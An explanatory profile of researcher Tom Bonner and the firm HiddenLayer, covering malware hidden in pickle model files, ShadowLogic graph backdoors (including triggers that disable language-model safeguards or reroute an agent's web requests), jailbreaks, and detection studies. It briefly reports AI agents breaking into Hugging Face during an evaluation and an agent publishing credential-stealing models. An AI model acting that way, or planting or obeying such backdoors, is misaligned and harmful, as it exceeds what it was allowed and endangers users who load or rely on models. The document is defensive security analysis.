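# Tom Bonner and HiddenLayer on malicious model files, hidden backdoors and jailbreaks

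## Who Tom Bonner is and what HiddenLayer does

Tom Bonner is a malware researcher who came to lead research at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He spent about two decades taking apart malicious software before he turned to AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots and image classifiers. He and his team argue that organisations should check a model as carefully as any other software before running it. They also argue that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does not secure the model by itself.

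Bonner has made the claim about checking models under his own name. In OWASP's *Malice in Chains* (2024), the summary of a talk at an application-security conference in Lisbon, he and his colleague Marta Janus described models as "essentially code" and said that attackers can exploit them like other programs. The claim about safety training rests largely on Policy Puppetry, a 2025 jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse). Other members of the team published that work without Bonner's name.

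### From antivirus work to AI

Bonner's early jobs were in software development and malware detection. According to *Tom Bonner*, a profile on The Org, which collects company organisation charts, he held several posts at the antivirus firm Norman Shark, served as chief technology officer and vice president of threat research at Promon, which protects mobile apps, and worked as a security consultant for Hewlett Packard Enterprise. He then became director of threat research at Cylance, whose antivirus product used a machine-learning model to recognise malware, and later distinguished threat researcher at BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance. In May 2019 he said he had been doing this work for eighteen years, so he started around 2001.

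He said so in CyberWire's *Steganography enables sophisticated OceanLotus payloads* (2019), a podcast interview about the malware research most closely related to his later work. OceanLotus is a hacking group that many analysts tie to the Vietnamese state. Bonner's team had found it using steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another, to hide malware in pictures. BlackBerry's *OceanLotus APT Group Leveraging Steganography* (2019) credits the white paper to the Cylance research team and does not name Bonner, but he explained the findings to the press and called a decoding script in the paper "my script".

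The group usually got into an organisation through phishing emails. It then left two files on the victim's disk, a small loader program and an ordinary-looking image with an encrypted program hidden inside. Each pixel of such an image has one byte for red, one for green and one for blue. The attackers changed only the bits that affect the colour least, three in the red byte, three in the green and two in the blue. Together these eight bits let each pixel carry one byte of the hidden program, while its colour shifted too little for anyone to see. The loader collected the bits, decrypted them and ran the result in memory, where security software had few chances to catch it. But one of the pictures, a manga character, had too few pixels for the whole program, so most of the data was added to the end of the file, which Bonner took to be an accident.

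Bonner told Threatpost's *OceanLotus APT Uses Steganography to Shroud Payloads* that the malware was "hiding in plain sight". He did not claim to have a reliable way of finding it. Analysis tools could spot hidden data only where they already knew the encoding, he told CyberWire, and OceanLotus seemed to have designed its own encoding with those tools in mind. A trivial change would break his script too. His advice was to assume that a determined attacker will get in, and to run software that watches how programs behave afterwards. (He recommended his employer's products first, and called the plug shameless.)

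Both ideas reappear in the AI work. *Malice in Chains* ends with a demonstration that uses steganography to hide ransomware in a model, much as OceanLotus hid malware in a picture. The case for external controls, which are safeguards that sit outside a model and monitor its inputs and outputs, resembles his 2019 advice about what to do once the first defence has failed.

At BlackBerry he also worked with people who later joined him at HiddenLayer. In 2021 BlackBerry published a book on Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, and again credited the work to its research team. Criminals use cracked or leaked copies of the tool. According to BlackBerry (2021), the book shows how to search the internet automatically for the servers that control the tool's malware, extract the settings of the malware they distribute, and use those settings to link the servers to known groups. Bonner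 presented the book with Eoin Wickens and Jim Simpson in a recorded discussion, BlackBerry's *Finding Beacons in the Dark*. Under his own by-line, Information Security Buzz's *Articles and Comments By Tom Bonner* lists two short comments from September 2020 on Emotet, a malware family then on the rise.

### His position and the works he signed

In 2022, when HiddenLayer was introducing its platform, Bonner was its senior director of adversarial machine learning research, according to Security Informed's *HiddenLayer*. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers deceive, corrupt or steal models. By June 2024 he was vice president of research, leading a team that investigates new attacks on AI systems. HiddenLayer used the same title when it quoted him in a press release on ShadowLogic, the team's work on backdoors.

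His position in late 2026 is less clear. The Org's profile lists him as senior vice president in the heading but vice president in the text. A HiddenLayer team list gives his title as vice president of research, but it is probably out of date, since it still lists his colleague Kasimir Schulz, now director of security research, under his earlier title of principal security researcher. HiddenLayer's research page of September 2026, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, names ten researchers, including Wickens, Simpson and Janus, but not Bonner. This is weak evidence that he has left, because a page introducing researchers may omit the executive they report to, and HiddenLayer has not announced his departure.

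Bonner co-wrote only the first of two works called *ShadowLogic*, which matters because press coverage tends to credit a company's research to whoever speaks for it. The first, a post on HiddenLayer's site (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), introduced a way to plant a backdoor in the map of operations that a model follows. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The second, a conference paper (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), applied the idea to language models.

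| Work | Date | Authors | Did Bonner sign it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of ransomware hidden in a model file | 2022 | Bonner and others at HiddenLayer | Yes |
| *Malice in Chains*, conference talk | 28 June 2024 | Bonner and Janus | Yes |
| *ShadowLogic*, company post | 10 October 2024 | Wickens, Schulz and Bonner | Yes |
| Policy Puppetry, company post | 2025 | Other HiddenLayer researchers | No |
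| *ShadowLogic*, conference paper | October 2025 | Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring | No |

### The company

HiddenLayer dates from 2022, but it traces its origin to a 2019 attack on Cylance, where its founders, Christopher "Tito" Sestito, Tanner Burns and Jim Ballard, then worked. Sestito led threat research there. HiddenLayer says the attackers used an inference attack on the model that Cylance relied on to recognise malicious Windows programs. In an inference attack, someone feeds a model many inputs and works out its weak points from the answers. The attackers could then produce malicious files that the model would pass as harmless, which exposed every Cylance customer. While dealing with the damage, the founders concluded that attackers would go after AI models next. The company's account does not identify the attackers or say whether any customer was infected, so it is better evidence that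 a model can be the weak part of a security product than of how much harm the attack did.

HiddenLayer sells protection for several stages of a model's life. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) describes a scanner that checks models, and the software packages they depend on, for tampering before a customer uses them. The company also runs simulated attacks on customers' models. Once a model is in service, another product monitors for attempts to steal it and for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model reads. Newer products cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, especially agents that write and ship code.

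On 2 September 2026 HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round. Delta-v Capital led it, and Ten Eleven Ventures, Morgan Stanley, Booz Allen Ventures and Microsoft's venture fund M12 joined. The company had previously raised a $6 million seed round and a $50 million round in 2023, so the new round brought its total to about $156 million. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* reported that the company would use the new money to monitor how agents behave in live use.

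HiddenLayer (2026) said in its announcement that annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold and that it had signed over 50 new platform customers in a year. Sestito put that revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, which implies it was below $10 million a year earlier. The company also said it helps secure a leading model provider with more than 700 million weekly users, but did not name the provider.

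Some of HiddenLayer's claims about its research are easier for outsiders to check than others. In *Inside HiddenLayer's Research Team*, a post on the company's site, Pearcy (2025) called the team the largest of its kind in the industry but gave no figures for other teams. The post also credited the team with more than 48 entries in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, where anyone can look them up.

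HiddenLayer's business depends on both of the claims set out at the start. Customers have a reason to buy its scanner if they accept that models need checking, and its monitoring if they doubt safety training. The company argued in its funding announcement that good design alone cannot make AI trustworthy and that companies have to keep testing their systems while they run. The team's results may well be right, but they come from a vendor, so independent confirmation counts for more than another post on the company's site.

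### How a model gets from training to use

A model is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output. The numbers that determine the output are called weights, and a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Training usually starts with random weights, runs examples through the calculation, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If *w* stands for the weights and *L* for the error, one step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough steps the model performs well, but people can learn only a little about how it works by looking at the weights.

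To keep the result, developers have to save it from the computer's memory to a model file, which they can load again later. Programmers call this serialization. Several file formats are in common use, and one of them, Python's built-in pickle format, can run code when someone loads the file, which a person who thinks of a model file as a table of numbers will not expect.

Training a large model is expensive, so most organisations start from one somebody else has trained. They find it on a model hub, a public site where people share models. The best known is Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps two million models on Hugging Face as a family tree, in which a model's children are the versions other people have made from it. Many of those versions come from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a new task. Merging several models into one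 was much rarer in the study. One model can have hundreds of descendants, so a flaw or planted behaviour in that model could reach many people who never downloaded it.

An organisation's AI supply chain is all the models, data, software and services it takes from others to build an AI product. With ordinary software, companies are in the habit of verifying that a file has not changed since its publisher released it, looking for the publisher's cryptographic signature and scanning for malware. Bonner and Janus complained in 2024 that hardly anyone did these things routinely for models. Some of that work has since begun, and HiddenLayer's researchers have taken part in an industry effort to develop a standard for signing models.

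Safety training deals with a different danger, the harmful answers that a working model might give. After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and refusals. Often they also ask people to compare pairs of answers, use those judgements to build a scoring system, and adjust the weights so that the model's answers score well. The model then refuses most harmful requests. But the refusals come from the same weights as everything else it does, with no separate mechanism to block requests, so the model may not refuse a request worded in a way that its training did not prepare it for.

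Safety training also doesn't protect against a malicious model file, because code hidden in the file can run while the model is loading, before the model has received a prompt it could refuse.

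## Malware hidden in model files

Bonner's team first studied model files that run malware on the computer that opens them. Python programmers had known about the underlying weakness for years. In 2022, Bonner and his colleagues demonstrated it with real ransomware.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A JSON file only describes values such as text, numbers and lists, which a program copies into memory when it reads the file. Pickle must also be able to rebuild almost any new kind of object that a Python programmer defines, so a pickle file holds a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of the 70 or so kinds of instruction only move values around, but four let a file fetch a Python function and call it. Legitimate model files use these four to reassemble the arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that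 runs commands on the computer. By default, Python makes either call without checking it.

Python's developers warn in the official documentation that the *pickle* module "is not secure". They tell programmers never to open pickle data that comes from an untrusted source or that someone could have tampered with. They recommend signing the data if tampering is a concern, and using a simpler format such as JSON for untrusted files. That advice is hard to follow on model hubs, where people routinely open files made by strangers. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, relied on pickle to save them.

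In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) listed 16 formats and marked nine of them as able to run code on loading. They revised parts of that list in *Malice in Chains*, which they also presented at the CanSecWest security conference in 2024. The 2022 list had included ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, but by 2024 they knew of no way to run code through it. They had marked TensorFlow's SavedModel format as safe, but later found that a model saved in it could read and write files on the computer. Although the model could not run arbitrary code directly, this access was enough to steal data or plant malware for another program to run later.

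### The ransomware study

The 2022 study used ResNet18, a small model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. PyTorch saves the model as an archive containing its weights and a pickle file that describes how to reassemble them. The researchers hid a program in the weights and added code to the pickle file to recover and run it. The program launched Quantum, a ransomware family that criminals were using at the time. Researchers usually show that such an attack works by making it open the Windows calculator, but the team chose ransomware because it hoped a destructive example would get more attention.

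When the team loaded the model on a Windows 10 machine, the ransomware ran in memory without any further action by the user, like the programs OceanLotus had hidden in pictures. Fickling, a tool the security company Trail of Bits had built to find dangerous instructions in pickle files, detected the more obvious ways of starting the code. It missed a less familiar one, which the team reported before publishing.

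According to Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models*, Janus said that the hijacked model still worked and that its accuracy was "not visibly affected". But the team published no accuracy figures from before and after the change. The team cited *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper by other researchers, for the claim that such changes do little harm.

ResNet18's largest layer shows how much data an attacker can hide. It holds 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 = 2,359,296 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the scale and the other 23 give the digits. Changing the last bit alters a weight by at most one part in 2²³, or about 8.4 million. If an attacker uses only that bit in each weight, the layer can hold about 295 kilobytes of hidden data. Using the last eight bits raises the capacity to about 2.4 megabytes. In the researchers' example, this changed a weight from −0.0078125 to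 roughly −0.0078127, a difference of about 0.003%.

Such changes are hard to find because the last bits of trained weights already look random, and so does encrypted data. Wickens and colleagues tried statistical tests, which sometimes exposed a plain script but often failed once the researchers encrypted it. Comparing the file with the original reveals a difference immediately, but only someone with a clean copy of the model can do this.

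But the hidden data does nothing until other code extracts it. Pickle made the ransomware run and steganography only helped it avoid detection, so an attacker who cared less about detection could put the malware straight into the pickle file. Wickens and colleagues therefore recommended looking for code that runs when the file loads rather than for odd weights.

### Bonner's argument for checking models

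In CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (February 2023), an interview he gave with Wickens, Bonner said data scientists were used to downloading models and loading them on their own machines or in the cloud without checking for tampering. Most security software did not examine models closely either. Because models had hardly any signing or integrity checks, a reputable supplier could pass a hijacked model on to its customers without anyone noticing. Hugging Face had recently begun scanning uploaded pickle files, but the team thought model hubs' controls often fell short.

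He described the skill an attacker needed as "actually quite low". Several people, including his own team, had already released tools for each part of the job, and an attacker only had to combine the tools. This was a fair description of making the file, but the attacker also has to get somebody to open it. Janus had suggested breaking into a hub and replacing a legitimate model, or compromising a company that supplies models to others. The team tried neither and instead loaded its own file on its own test machine. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model file can deliver malware, but provides little evidence of how often attackers would succeed.

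Bonner's first advice was not to load downloaded models on a company computer or in an expensive cloud system, where an attacker could use the hardware to mine cryptocurrency. He also recommended scanning models for malware and opening them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing behaviour that no model needs, such as starting a command window. He said suppliers should build models so that customers can verify that a file is intact. But a scanner may miss a new technique, malware may stay inactive in a sandbox, and an integrity check helps only if the original file was clean.

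### The search for real attacks

When the interviewer asked whether criminals were already using the technique, Bonner said his team was "just starting to uncover" such attacks. Two months earlier, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) had described three malicious files uploaded to public repositories that year. The files delivered Cobalt Strike and two similar tools, Mythic and Metasploit.

HiddenLayer presented the files as a sign of active exploitation but admitted it could not be certain anyone had used them in a real attack. Its best evidence was that the servers the files contacted also appeared in other malware, which made an innocent test less likely. But judging by the instructions the company printed, none of the three files contained a model. They launched the malware and stopped, and one had the file name of a website icon. The files are better evidence that attackers were using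 pickle than that attackers were targeting people who download models.

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) described three samples that did contain models, all from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. One person had uploaded two of them within six minutes. Both tried to give an attacker remote control but connected only to the same machine or to a private network, and HiddenLayer thought they probably came from an authorised security exercise. The third hid a program in its weights, much as the 2022 study had, but the program only displayed a message saying that the computer was compromised. Its maker had uploaded it about half an hour after building it, perhaps to see whether antivirus products would detect it. None of the products flagged any of the three files, though HiddenLayer said that its own scanner detected them all.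 The survey was therefore much better evidence for Bonner's complaint about security software than for the claim of real attacks.

Samples on hubs were hard to interpret for the same reason. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a 2024 news summary, described a model on Hugging Face that tried to connect to a remote computer. It noted that many flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

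In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two more models to Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, the models connected to a fixed internet address and had got past the hub's scanner, Picklescan. The scanner missed them partly because it first checked that a pickle file was valid, whereas Python runs the instructions as it reads them. A damaged file could therefore run its malicious code before Python reached the damage. Picklescan also relied on a list of known dangerous functions, so it could miss new ones. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner was improved to handle damaged files.

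Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models for ReversingLabs, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than part of an attack. ReversingLabs still argued that the method put developers at risk. That is reasonable, because the files had got past a working defence on the largest model hub, and an attacker could have done the same. But a successful test cannot show how many attackers were using the method or whether they had any victims.

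### The weakness in Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face's main response to the security risk of pickle was Safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. To encourage people to switch, the company ran a service that converted PyTorch models to Safetensors and sent the new version to the model's owner as a proposed change. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model.

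Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service had to load the original model file before converting it, so a malicious model could run code on the service itself. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) showed that an attacker could have used this to steal the conversion bot's credentials and propose changes to any repository as the bot. An attacker could also have tampered with every model that passed through the service. The researchers confirmed that they could run code there but stopped before taking the credentials. They told Hugging Face before publishing.

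The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of compromise in the one Google model it singled out, which had been downloaded 3.8 million times in a month. HiddenLayer also asked whether someone could have exploited the service earlier, but had no evidence that anyone had.

Trail of Bits had already reported the basic flaw in its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the Safetensors library that listed the PyTorch conversion tool as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. HiddenLayer then demonstrated what the flaw meant for a public service that model owners trusted. Neither finding means that a Safetensors file itself can run code.

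### Model files in 2026

Safer formats are now common, but many models still use pickle. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the Hugging Face models it studied existed only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. People downloaded these pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month, and downloads of pickle models were rising. Owners who converted a model to Safetensors often kept the old pickle file for compatibility.

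*DITTO* (2026), a newer study, found pickle-based models in 929 of 10,023 recently created, popular repositories, or 9.3%. The lower share may mean new projects are moving away from pickle, but the two studies sampled different models, so the figures do not establish a decline.

Users are also better protected when loading a file. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of model scanners, cites PyTorch's restricted loading mode and PickleBall, a tool that limits what a pickle file may do. Hugging Face combines its own pickle scanning with products from outside companies, so Bonner's 2023 complaint about missing checks no longer applies to the largest hub.

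The scan results still leave users with much to decide. Of the 8,859 pickle files in *DITTO* with a valid scan result, Hugging Face marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The caution label, which covered a third of these files, did not settle whether they were dangerous. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. Scanning for malicious code also cannot detect a backdoor that works without it.

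It is unclear how many models are signed in 2026. Signing would help with the hijacked supplier that Bonner described, because customers could see that a file had changed since the publisher signed it. It would not help against a publisher who uploads malware on purpose, or against an impostor if users do not check who signed the file.

By 2026 there was little doubt that attackers were using model hubs. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model, which had become the top trending repository on Hugging Face. Its instructions were to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number.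 Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked machine-generated. Scanning the model's weights would not have detected the malware, because it came through a separate script.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset instead of a model file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its AI agents had broken in during a security evaluation. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analysed 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories. The files cover less than nine hours of the five-day intrusion.

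Two cases came to light in late November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reported on an AI agent that had published fake models designed to steal credentials. The first model stole the agent's own credentials when the agent tested it, and Hugging Face showed no warning for a second. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that found them, saw no sign of a real victim.

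In the other case, attackers put malware inside the model file itself. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format people use to run language models on their own computers. Two of them contained a program that would give an attacker remote control of a Windows machine. Pickle files can run such a program when loaded, but GGUF files do not, so the attackers altered the models to produce messages asking users to start it themselves.

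The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, which the headline presents as victims. The number of victims could be lower, because one person can download a file several times, and a person who downloaded one of the two models with the remote-control program would still have had to follow its request. Five models are a tiny share of the hub, but Düzgün counted only GGUF cases and left out malicious pickle files. He also warned that antivirus products did not detect the compressed version of the malware. HiddenLayer had reported the same kind of failure with its samples from VirusTotal nearly four years earlier.

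## Backdoors in a model's computational graph

A model file can do harm without containing malware. ShadowLogic, a technique that Bonner and two colleagues published in October 2024, puts a backdoor in the model's computational graph, the description of its calculations saved in the file. A scanner that looks only for malicious code will not find it.

### The graph and the added branch

A model's computational graph maps the steps that turn its input into its output. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), a HiddenLayer study, includes a simple example, a small classifier that decides whether a picture from a security camera contains a person. The picture passes through three layers that pick out visual features and two that weigh those features to produce two scores, one for "person" and one for "not person". A diagram of this graph is a single line of boxes joined by arrows.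 Training changes the weights inside the boxes but leaves the developer's arrangement of boxes and arrows unchanged.

ONNX, TensorFlow and several other formats save the graph in the model file, so an attacker who can edit the file can add a branch to the graph. Each picture then goes through both the original model and the new branch, which looks for a trigger, such as a mark in the corner. The altered model returns the original model's answer unless the trigger is present, in which case it returns the answer the attacker wants. It scores as well as the original on ordinary test pictures, so checking its accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor.

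Older backdoors are stored in a model's weights. In BadNets, a 2017 attack from New York University, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and mislabels them, and the model learns to connect the trigger with the wrong label. This requires control over the training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin instead edited the weights of trained models directly, without poisoned data. Their backdoors worked on at least 96% of pictures with the trigger and reduced the models' accuracy by at most about 3%.

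ShadowLogic needs no training data and no training run. The attacker still has to alter the file and get somebody to use it.

### The 2024 demonstrations

Wickens and colleagues first added a branch to a ResNet image classifier. They published results for 11 pictures and a copy of each with a red square in the corner. The altered model labelled all 11 plain pictures correctly but mislabelled all 11 marked copies as "tench", a fish. The original ResNet labelled both sets correctly, so the added branch caused the errors, not the red square alone.

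Another version used the model's own output as the trigger, so the picture needed no mark. It changed every answer of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". The team showed this on four pictures.

Wickens and colleagues next altered YOLO, a system that finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person when a cup was also in view. An intruder could then hide from a camera by carrying a cup. They said that the model ran as well as before but gave no measurements. Finally, they made Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 answer a trigger word with a preset sentence stating that it had been jailbroken. The model had not been jailbroken, because the branch only inserted stored text and left the safety training in place.

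The demonstrations show that the idea works on three kinds of model. They do not show how often an attack would succeed, because the team chose a handful of inputs and did not test whether a trigger would still work in poor light, from a different camera angle or after image compression.

Bonner's colleagues later produced more harmful versions. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring reported that a trigger phrase switched off the safeguards of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, with a success rate above 60% on malicious requests. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) showed a tool-using Phi-4 model sending its web requests through an attacker's server while its answers looked normal.

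### Earlier graph backdoors

Academic researchers had already published much of the idea when HiddenLayer, in its 2024 post, called the method "novel" and said that such backdoors introduced "a whole new class of model vulnerabilities".

The closest forerunner is *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021). Li and colleagues added a bypass to finished models of the kind that run on phones, which replaced the model's answer when it detected a trigger object. The backdoor responded to the trigger 93.5% of the time in a test on photographs from 30 users, and the models' accuracy on normal pictures fell by no more than 1.4%. Li and colleagues also examined 116 Android apps and found 54 whose models an attacker could easily replace with backdoored ones.

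*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that survives when a victim copies a model's design, discards its weights and retrains it from scratch. In one experiment, the victim retrained the model to recognise celebrities, and a small checkerboard in the corner of the picture made it identify everyone as Will Smith. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave, and the backdoored design slightly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

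Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed both limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), eight months before HiddenLayer's announcement. They showed how to build a backdoor for any trigger and any chosen answer, and how to add it to an already trained model.

HiddenLayer's post cites BadNets and one other academic paper on backdoors, but none of these three. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* repeated the claim of a new class of backdoor, and the only earlier backdoors it mentioned were from the training phase. HiddenLayer added a wider range of targets. The experiments in the three papers were mainly on image classifiers, while Bonner's team also altered an object detector and a language model.

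### Persistence through fine-tuning

In its 2024 press release, HiddenLayer said that ShadowLogic backdoors "persist through fine-tuning". Neither the release nor the technical post reported an experiment testing this. In the release, Bonner called graph backdoors "a critical concern".

There was good reason to believe the claim, since fine-tuning changes weights and the added branch need not have any. Langford and colleagues had proved that a suitable branch survives any amount of retraining. In their design, the branch also stops pictures with the trigger from affecting the rest of the network during training, so the model cannot learn to work around it.

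HiddenLayer published its own test in August 2025. Ring and Divyanshu put a ShadowLogic backdoor in the security-camera classifier so that a red square in the top left corner always produced "not person". For comparison, they trained a conventional backdoor into another copy, using data in which 30% of the pictures of people had the red square and the wrong label. They then fine-tuned both copies on clean data, as a customer might.

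| Model | Correct on normal pictures | Attacker's answer on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Trained-in backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Trained-in backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model gave the attacker's answer 36.16% of the time, presumably because it often fails to spot people anyway. Fine-tuning removed the trained-in backdoor, since the backdoored model then gave that answer no more often than the original did. Ring and Divyanshu wrote that fine-tuning had more than halved the backdoor's effect. Fine-tuning did not affect the ShadowLogic backdoor, which also kept working when the researchers converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for Nvidia's chips.

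This experiment used one small classifier, one trigger and one short training run, and the trained-in backdoor was a weak comparison because it damaged the model's normal accuracy from the start. Bober-Irizar and colleagues provide stronger, independent evidence. When they fine-tuned a German traffic-sign model on Belgian signs, the backdoor in the architecture remained. A BadNets backdoor faded gradually, and a hand-edited one disappeared after a single pass through the data, although Hong and colleagues had designed that type to resist fine-tuning.

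Persistence is therefore the best supported of HiddenLayer's claims about ShadowLogic, but it should not be overstated. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey from the Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp wrote that ShadowLogic survives full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but HiddenLayer's 2024 post contains no such test. The backdoor also lasts only as long as the altered graph, so a developer could remove it by moving the weights into a clean copy of the architecture.

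### Finding the branch

Anyone who opens the altered file in a graph viewer can see the backdoor as an extra branch, although Wickens and colleagues warned of "undetectable backdoors". The diagrams in their post show the backdoor in red. A reader with a clean copy of the model can also compare the two graphs. In the security-camera model the difference is obvious, because the clean graph is a single line and the altered one splits as soon as the picture enters.

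A large model is harder to inspect, especially without a clean copy to compare it with. Langford and colleagues advised users to check the graph after software has optimised it, but warned that this is not foolproof. Part of the harmless object detector YOLOv5 looks much like a backdoor, and an attacker can disguise a real one as an ordinary part of the model.

People who read a model's source code often miss the backdoor. Langford and colleagues gave 11 students and researchers at a university two minutes with each network and told them that it might contain a backdoor. The participants found the backdoors in about 37% of cases and often suspected harmless code. In January 2024, Langford's team also tested two chatbots, whose models are now far out of date. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but raised false alarms, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found none.

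*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result with 14 machine-learning practitioners. Each received a clean and a backdoored version of two models, without being told which was which. In the first 15 minutes nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and another five minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other. The added code made up 1–1.5% of each file. Both studies were small and tested people reading code by eye. A program that compared a suspect file with a trusted copy would have shown the changed lines.

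Briglia and colleagues also built an automatic detector that works while the model is running. It learns from clean examples how a model's internal values normally change from one layer to the next, then flags inputs that break the pattern. On an image-search model, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 inputs with the trigger (92.4%) but also flagged 9.93% of normal ones. On a model that answers questions about pictures, it caught all 500 inputs with the trigger and flagged 2.6% of normal ones.

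Those are good results for a detector that had never seen a backdoor, but one false alarm in ten searches would be too many for a busy service. The researchers also tested it only against their own attack, which changes the model's internal values. A branch that replaces only the final answer, like the one in HiddenLayer's ResNet, might leave those values unchanged and go undetected.

HiddenLayer says its scanner detects ShadowLogic by examining the graph before anyone runs the model. Ring and Divyanshu showed it flagging their backdoored classifier, but one detection doesn't establish how often the scanner misses a disguised branch or flags a harmless one. No outside group appears to have published a test of the scanner on graph backdoors.

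### ShadowGenes and a model's ancestry

To detect ShadowLogic, HiddenLayer's team wrote signatures, which describe patterns to look for in a model's graph. HiddenLayer said its researchers then realised they could adapt these signatures to identify a model's family, meaning a group of models with a shared design, such as ResNet.

Schulz and Evans (2025) described the method in *ShadowGenes*. Most models repeat a small arrangement of operations many times, and the arrangement differs between model families. ShadowGenes first translates a model's graph into a common form, so the file format doesn't matter. It then groups each unbranched run of operations into a block and compares the arrangement of blocks with signatures that the researchers wrote by studying diagrams of known models. A signature can allow small variations and require a pattern to appear a minimum number of times.

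They tested ShadowGenes on a public collection of 1,483 ONNX models from 104 families, and had signatures for 101 of those families. It identified 1,430 models (96.42%) correctly and made seven false matches, for a precision of 99.51%. The average success rate across families was 97.49%, slightly higher than 96.42%, because it weighted every family equally and ShadowGenes usually identified every model in the small ones.

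The signatures recognised only 8 of 15 MNASNet models and 135 of 166 EfficientNets. Early signatures for the language model BERT also matched models derived from it, such as RoBERTa. Signatures written for recent versions of ONNX missed models in older versions, which store one common operation as several smaller ones. Schulz and Evans corrected many such errors by refining the signatures during testing, and they relabelled some models according to their file names. The final figures therefore show how well the signatures fit this collection, and accuracy on models outside it could be lower.

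In an early example, HiddenLayer (2025) ran its existing signatures on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The signatures matched general structures that many language models share. To recognise DeepSeek-R1 itself, the team had to find what was distinctive about its graph.

Knowing a model's family helps to expose a false description, such as when a publisher offers a file as a text model but its graph matches an image classifier. An inspector who knows the family also knows what the graph should look like, and can more easily spot an extra branch.

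A model that matches a family signature may still have a backdoor. A ResNet with a ShadowLogic branch still contains the usual ResNet pattern, so it would probably match. Finding the branch requires a separate search for parts of the graph that do not belong. If an attacker has poisoned the training data or edited the weights instead, the graph may be identical to the original.

The graph alone also can't establish a model's exact descent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) notes that a model and its fine-tuned versions all have the same architecture. Telling parent from child therefore takes other evidence, such as differences between their weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) likewise treats finding a model's family and working out which version came from which as separate problems. Solving both would still not show whether somebody had tampered with the model along the way.

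### Evidence of real use

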